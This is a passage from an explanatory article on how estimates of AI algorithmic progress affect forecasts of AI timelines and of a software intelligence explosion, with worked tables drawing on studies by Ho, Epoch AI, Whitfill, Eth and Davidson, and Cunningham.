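The gap between insiders' estimates and those based on recent models may be smaller than it looks, because they cover different stages of training. Amodei's 4× excludes reasoning training, while benchmark scores for recent models reflect some of its gains. If Anthropic's informal 3× for post-training is a separate gain, multiplying it by Amodei's 4× gives 12× a year, which is between the main result of the 2025 benchmark study and Scher's median of 16×. It would also be close to Ho's 10× for all training. But both the 4× and the 3× are guesses from the same company, and nobody has shown that they don't overlap.

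The starting points also differ. A commenter on MIRI's analysis notes that earlier studies usually try to track the most efficient algorithms available, while Scher tracks how quickly anyone can match the most capable models, some of which used compute inefficiently. A laboratory that already has efficient algorithms would see slower progress in its own work than a chart starting from a rival's inefficient model would show, even if both measurements were accurate.

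## Effects on forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff

An error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress can shift the forecast date of an AI capability by many years or not at all, depending on what else the forecaster has taken from the historical record. Forecasts of takeoff, meaning how fast AI will improve once it can do AI research itself, instead use the rate as evidence of how much progress a given amount of research produces.

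### Waiting for a compute threshold

The simplest timeline forecast assumes that a capability needs a certain amount of effective compute and asks when the largest training run will reach it. In orders of magnitude, growth in physical compute and algorithmic progress add up, so

years to wait = gap in OOM ÷ (compute growth + algorithmic progress, both in OOM a year)

The table shows how long it would take to close a gap of 6 OOM at four rates of algorithmic progress, first with physical compute growing 4.1× (0.61 OOM) a year, then with that growth reduced to 1.6× (0.2 OOM) a year. These numbers are illustrations, not predictions.

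| Algorithmic progress per year | Wait if compute grows 4.1× a year | Wait if compute grows 1.6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 years | 12.0 years |
| 3× | 5.5 years | 8.9 years |
| 10× | 3.7 years | 5.0 years |
| 50× | 2.6 years | 3.2 years |

Anson Ho's 80% interval for the rate of algorithmic progress runs from 2× to 50×. The forecasts at those two rates are four years apart in the middle column and nearly nine years apart in the last. As long as compute grows fast, it limits how far a wrong rate can shift the forecast, because the wait would be under ten years even with no algorithmic progress.

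A forecaster who uses only a central rate will also tend to predict too short a wait. In orders of magnitude, 10× is halfway between 2× and 50×. The wait at 10× is 3.7 years, but if 2× and 50× are equally likely, the average wait is 4.6 years, because slow progress adds more time than fast progress saves.

The rate of algorithmic progress can affect a forecast twice, through how much of the compute gap has already closed and how fast the rest will close. Forecasters usually state a compute requirement in terms of the algorithms of a particular year, and progress since then has already closed part of the gap. Suppose a requirement stated in 2020 seems to be 6 OOM away in 2026, assuming that algorithms improved 3× a year in between. If they actually improved 10× a year, the remaining gap is only 2.9 OOM. With algorithms still improving 10× a year, closing that gap would take 1.8 years, compared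 with 3.7 years for the full 6 OOM.

### When the error cancels

A forecaster can fit the relationship between capability and effective compute to past data instead of guessing a threshold. Suppose a capability score has risen 10 points a year while physical compute grew 0.61 OOM a year. If algorithms improved 2× a year, effective compute grew 0.91 OOM a year and each OOM was worth 10.9 points. If they improved 10× a year, effective compute grew 1.61 OOM a year and each OOM was worth 6.2 points. Both estimates lead to a forecast of another 10 points a year if the compute and algorithmic trends continue, because overestimating algorithmic progress causes an offsetting underestimate of what each OOM is worth.

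They no longer cancel if compute growth slows. In the same illustration, with compute growth cut to 0.2 OOM a year, the score would rise at 55% of its past rate if algorithms improve 2× a year and at 74% if they improve 10×. A milestone five years away on the old trend would be 9.1 years away in the first case and 6.7 in the second.

This calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute growth slows, which may be too optimistic because laboratories need compute to test ideas, and some innovations save more compute at larger scales. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, the score rises at 33% of its past rate and the milestone is 15 years away, whatever the past algorithmic rate was. Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute therefore matters more in this example than whether its past rate was 2× or 10×.

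### How forecasting models use the rate

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, a well-known threshold forecast, originally gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho reports an argument by the writer Scott Alexander that this may have been more than a decade too late, because Cotra underestimated software progress. Part of the underestimate came from a deliberate adjustment, which Cotra made partly because models can improve on benchmarks without improving as much at real work. Ho thinks her more recent date for transformative AI is somewhere in the 2030s. The worry about benchmarks is still reasonable, but the example shows how large an error a cautious adjustment can cause in a threshold model's forecast.

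In 2023, Epoch AI published a threshold forecast that treats the algorithmic rate as a probability distribution. It takes the compute requirement from the Direct Approach, a framework that uses scaling laws to estimate how much training a model would need before its work was hard to distinguish from a human expert's. Epoch AI then simulates many futures, drawing values for investment, hardware and algorithmic progress for each.

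The algorithmic part of each simulation has three inputs:

- A baseline rate from image recognition, centred on 0.4 OOM a year with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775. In annual factors, that is 2.5×, with a range of 1.8× to 6×.
- A "domain transfer multiplier", which allows progress towards transformative AI to be faster or slower than progress in image recognition. Epoch AI's staff chose its distribution in an internal poll, and its median is about 0.66.
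- A limit on total algorithmic gains, also from a poll, with a median of about 5.2 OOM.

The multiplier lowers the central rate from 2.5× to 1.8× a year. If the multiplier is independent of the baseline, a rough combination of the two distributions gives an 80% interval of about 1.3× to 4× a year. Most central estimates from recent models are above that range. But replacing 1.8× with 10× would not be enough to update the forecast, because progress at 10× a year would reach the median limit in about five years.

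The published description is also inconsistent. Its appendix gives a baseline of 0.55 OOM a year, with a spread that matches an older poll, but the update log says Epoch AI replaced the poll with the image-recognition estimate in July 2023. A baseline of 0.55 would give 2.3× a year after the multiplier. The model's median date for transformative AI is 2029, and its 10th and 90th percentiles are 2025 and 2084. Epoch AI presents these dates as implications of the trends, not as its overall view.

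Epoch AI took a different approach in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy. Here the rate of software progress is a result of the simulation. Software efficiency S grows according to

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is investment in software research, θ sets how productive that investment is, and λ sets how strongly progress responds to it. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Progress then slows unless investment keeps growing. This is more realistic than a fixed yearly rate, but past rates still matter, because someone has to choose values for θ, φ and λ. The model also has only one measure of software efficiency, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this ignores differences between scales of compute.

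Whitfill and colleagues go furthest in tying algorithmic progress to compute. Their forecast assumes that the time horizon of AI agents depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic progress depends only on the compute used for experiments. When experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at a fixed multiple of its growth. The past algorithmic rate then drops out of the forecast:

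future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth. The result is a single path with no probability distribution. The estimate of 3.5× a year for algorithmic progress is a by-product, so its very wide interval does not affect the forecast dates.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, under which its compute grows at close to the past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI agents would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. These dates are based on a horizon that doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so a faster trend since then would bring them forward.

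To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line, as the model requires. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after they adjusted for models trained with an inefficient mix of parameters and data. The line flattened slightly at the top. If the flattening is real, the delay for week-long tasks becomes seven years instead of two.

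This test does not show that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, which is the more important assumption. Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers as an input. Using an earlier estimate of how much researchers contribute at OpenAI, and assuming that staff numbers keep growing 1.6× a year, they found that halving compute growth would lower horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The forecast is therefore not very sensitive to human labour. This result does not extend to AI labour, because the model assumes there is no feedback in which AI researchers speed up progress without more compute.

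*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of horizons only somewhat, and that more investment in algorithms will make up part of the loss. It also notes that long forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a working month. At a doubling time of 218 days, reaching a one-month horizon would take 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon would add 218 days to that forecast, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years. The paper predicts that AI will automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time to a one-month horizon.

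### Returns to software research

Once AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, better software could produce more or better automated researchers, who would improve the software further. If this made progress keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, it would be a software intelligence explosion. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that whether this happens depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

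They illustrate it with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second takes six papers, which the two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

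Now suppose that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes 1.5 months and the third just over one. If this continued forever, efficiency would become infinite eight months after the start. Real progress would run into physical limits, but nobody knows how far away they are.

The pace of progress stays constant when r = 1, because each doubling takes twice as much research as the last but twice as many researchers do it. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The slowing example has an r of about 0.63 and the accelerating one about 1.7. Progress can be fast for a while even when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in under a year.

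### What a faster measured rate does to r

If algorithmic efficiency and research input have both grown steadily, past growth rates give an estimate of r:

r = ln(annual factor of algorithmic progress) ÷ ln(annual factor of research input)

Cunningham and colleagues use 3× a year for both algorithmic progress and the growth of research input, which puts r exactly at the threshold. They take the algorithmic rate from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study and base the growth of research input on staff numbers and computing capacity. The next table keeps their figure for research input and changes only the rate of algorithmic progress.

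| Algorithmic progress per year | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.63 | 1.5 times |
| 3× | 1.0 | The same |
| 10× | 2.1 | 0.70 times |
| 50× | 3.6 | 0.61 times |

Ho's interval of 2× to 50× is therefore consistent with both a clear slowdown and a rapid explosion. Ho writes that moving from 3× to 10× a year should raise estimates of r "several-fold". Under the formula, r would only double, because it depends on the logarithm of the annual factor. Tripling r would take progress of 27× a year.

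Even the doubling may be too much, because it assumes that research input grew as fast as before. Ho's 10× includes post-training, to which laboratories now devote far more staff, data and compute. If the research input behind the 10× grew 5× a year, r would be 1.4. The formula also requires steady growth, but Ho thinks progress may have sped up recently.

Eth and Davidson reported estimates of r for several fields. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th percentile of 2.4. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They also made a rough estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, by dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by 7% annual growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees.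 They advised treating this last estimate with great caution.

The value of r for image recognition depends heavily on the estimated rate of progress. For a given growth in research input, r is inversely proportional to the halving time. The estimate of 1.4 corresponds to a halving time of about nine months. With the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found at AlexNet's level of performance, r would be about 0.8, below the threshold.

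Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate of r to a best guess of about 1 to 4. Improvements after training multiply the gains from better training, which could raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities that efficiency measures miss could plausibly raise it by another factor of two. These adjustments are judgements, and newer estimates such as Ho's 10× could already include some of the gains, so applying the adjustments in full to 10× could count those gains twice.

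Other takeoff models offer less independent support than they seem to. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) notes that it relies heavily on the same 2024 study of research returns as Eth and Davidson's paper does.

### Progress that came from compute, not researchers

All these estimates of r are based on the assumption that research produces all algorithmic progress. Ho argues that this is a serious mistake, because some of the measured progress comes from using scale-dependent innovations in ever larger training runs. That part of the progress would stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

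Curves fitted to controlled experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply that growth in training compute alone increases the transformer's advantage over LSTMs by about 63% a year. If measured algorithmic progress is 3× a year and includes this increase, the remaining progress is 1.8× a year and r falls from 1.0 to 0.56. If measured progress is 10× a year, the remainder is 6.1× and r falls from 2.1 to 1.7. These figures are rough illustrations, since the curves come from very small models and a study that starts from a transformer would include less of the effect. For r to fall from 2.1 to below 1, growing compute would have to account for more than half of the measured progress on a logarithmic scale.

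Ho thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before looking into this, though he does not rule it out. He says one weakness in the argument is that gains from better data may not depend on training compute in the same way, so AI researchers might be able to keep making progress by building better training tasks.

Fixed hardware also limits how many experiments researchers can run. Eth and Davidson cut their estimate of r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 mainly for this reason. They add that past researchers could pick the easiest improvements at each new scale of compute, and that easy improvements would run out sooner if compute were fixed.

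They also suggest several ways around the problem. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. Researchers could also focus on prompting and fine-tuning, which need little compute. The length of training runs might delay an explosion but need not prevent it. If efficiency improves 30-fold, developers can use a factor of three to shorten training and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model.

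The effect of efficiency gains on the compute needed per experiment matters most, because it can reverse the conclusion of the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues. Under their assumptions, progress slows if experimental compute stops growing. But if every doubling of algorithmic efficiency also doubled the number of useful experiments the same chips could run, progress would accelerate whenever r was above 1, even though compute was still the only input. This effect would be much weaker if experiments had to be close to the size of the largest models to be informative, and developers used efficiency gains to build more capable models instead of running more experiments. Historical growth rates cannot distinguish between the two cases, because compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency grew together.

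### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

In their September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback before AI has automated all of AI research. They ask whether progress would speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Their back-of-the-envelope calculation suggests that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for this, though they seem to be getting stronger.

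The calculation follows a gain around the loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × research effort gained per point of capability × points gained from better algorithms > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method of the 2025 benchmark study. They estimate from a regression of scores on training compute that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. This equals 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm, which the formula uses. With r at 1, each point of capability would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

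They estimate the actual return at about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output, which is about 9% a point when compounded over those 16 points. The comparison is loose because the staff were asked about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

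The threshold also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. At 10× a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But changing only the algorithmic rate is inconsistent. If algorithms improved faster in the past, effective compute also grew faster, so each doubling of it must have added less capability to produce the observed progress. The same cancellation occurs in timeline forecasts. The last column below adjusts for it, assuming that 3× a year and the published 4.5 points per doubling fit the past trend and that physical compute grew 4.1× a year.

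| Algorithmic progress per year | Threshold per ECI point, capability slope unchanged | Threshold per ECI point, slope adjusted to fit past progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 24% | 20% |
| 3× | 15% | 15% |
| 10× | 7% | 11% |
| 50× | 4% | 9% |

After the adjustment, a return of 9% is below the threshold if algorithmic progress is 10× a year and roughly equal to it at 50×. The conclusion that feedback is still too weak therefore depends less on the rate of algorithmic progress than it first appears to.

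The 9% figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and that labour is only one input to research. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If research effort rises with the cube root of labour, as that share would suggest, a fourfold increase in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

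An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If staff output had doubled over only the last four points, the same crude measure would give a return of about 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to keep growing as models become more useful for research, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the return, which is to multiply the share of research spending used to run AI researchers by a factor for the value of better models. Older studies imply that this factor is between 0.15 and 0.3 per ECI point, so laboratories would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI to reach a 15% return. No public data show the current share. They think it is probably still low, but it may be rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research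 compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Such growth would also mean that total research input is increasing faster than 3× a year, which would lower r unless algorithmic progress also sped up.

Acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in training, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced its compute to nothing, overall efficiency would only double. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a similar pattern when it had AI agents try to speed up NanoGPT training. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than human contributors' progress did.

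There are few direct forecasts of an acceleration. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%. Ho gives around a 15% chance of an extreme takeoff, with five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year, if AI automates AI research. The METR forecasts predate most of the 2026 evidence on AI agents in research, and Ho's figure is a personal guess, not derived from a model.
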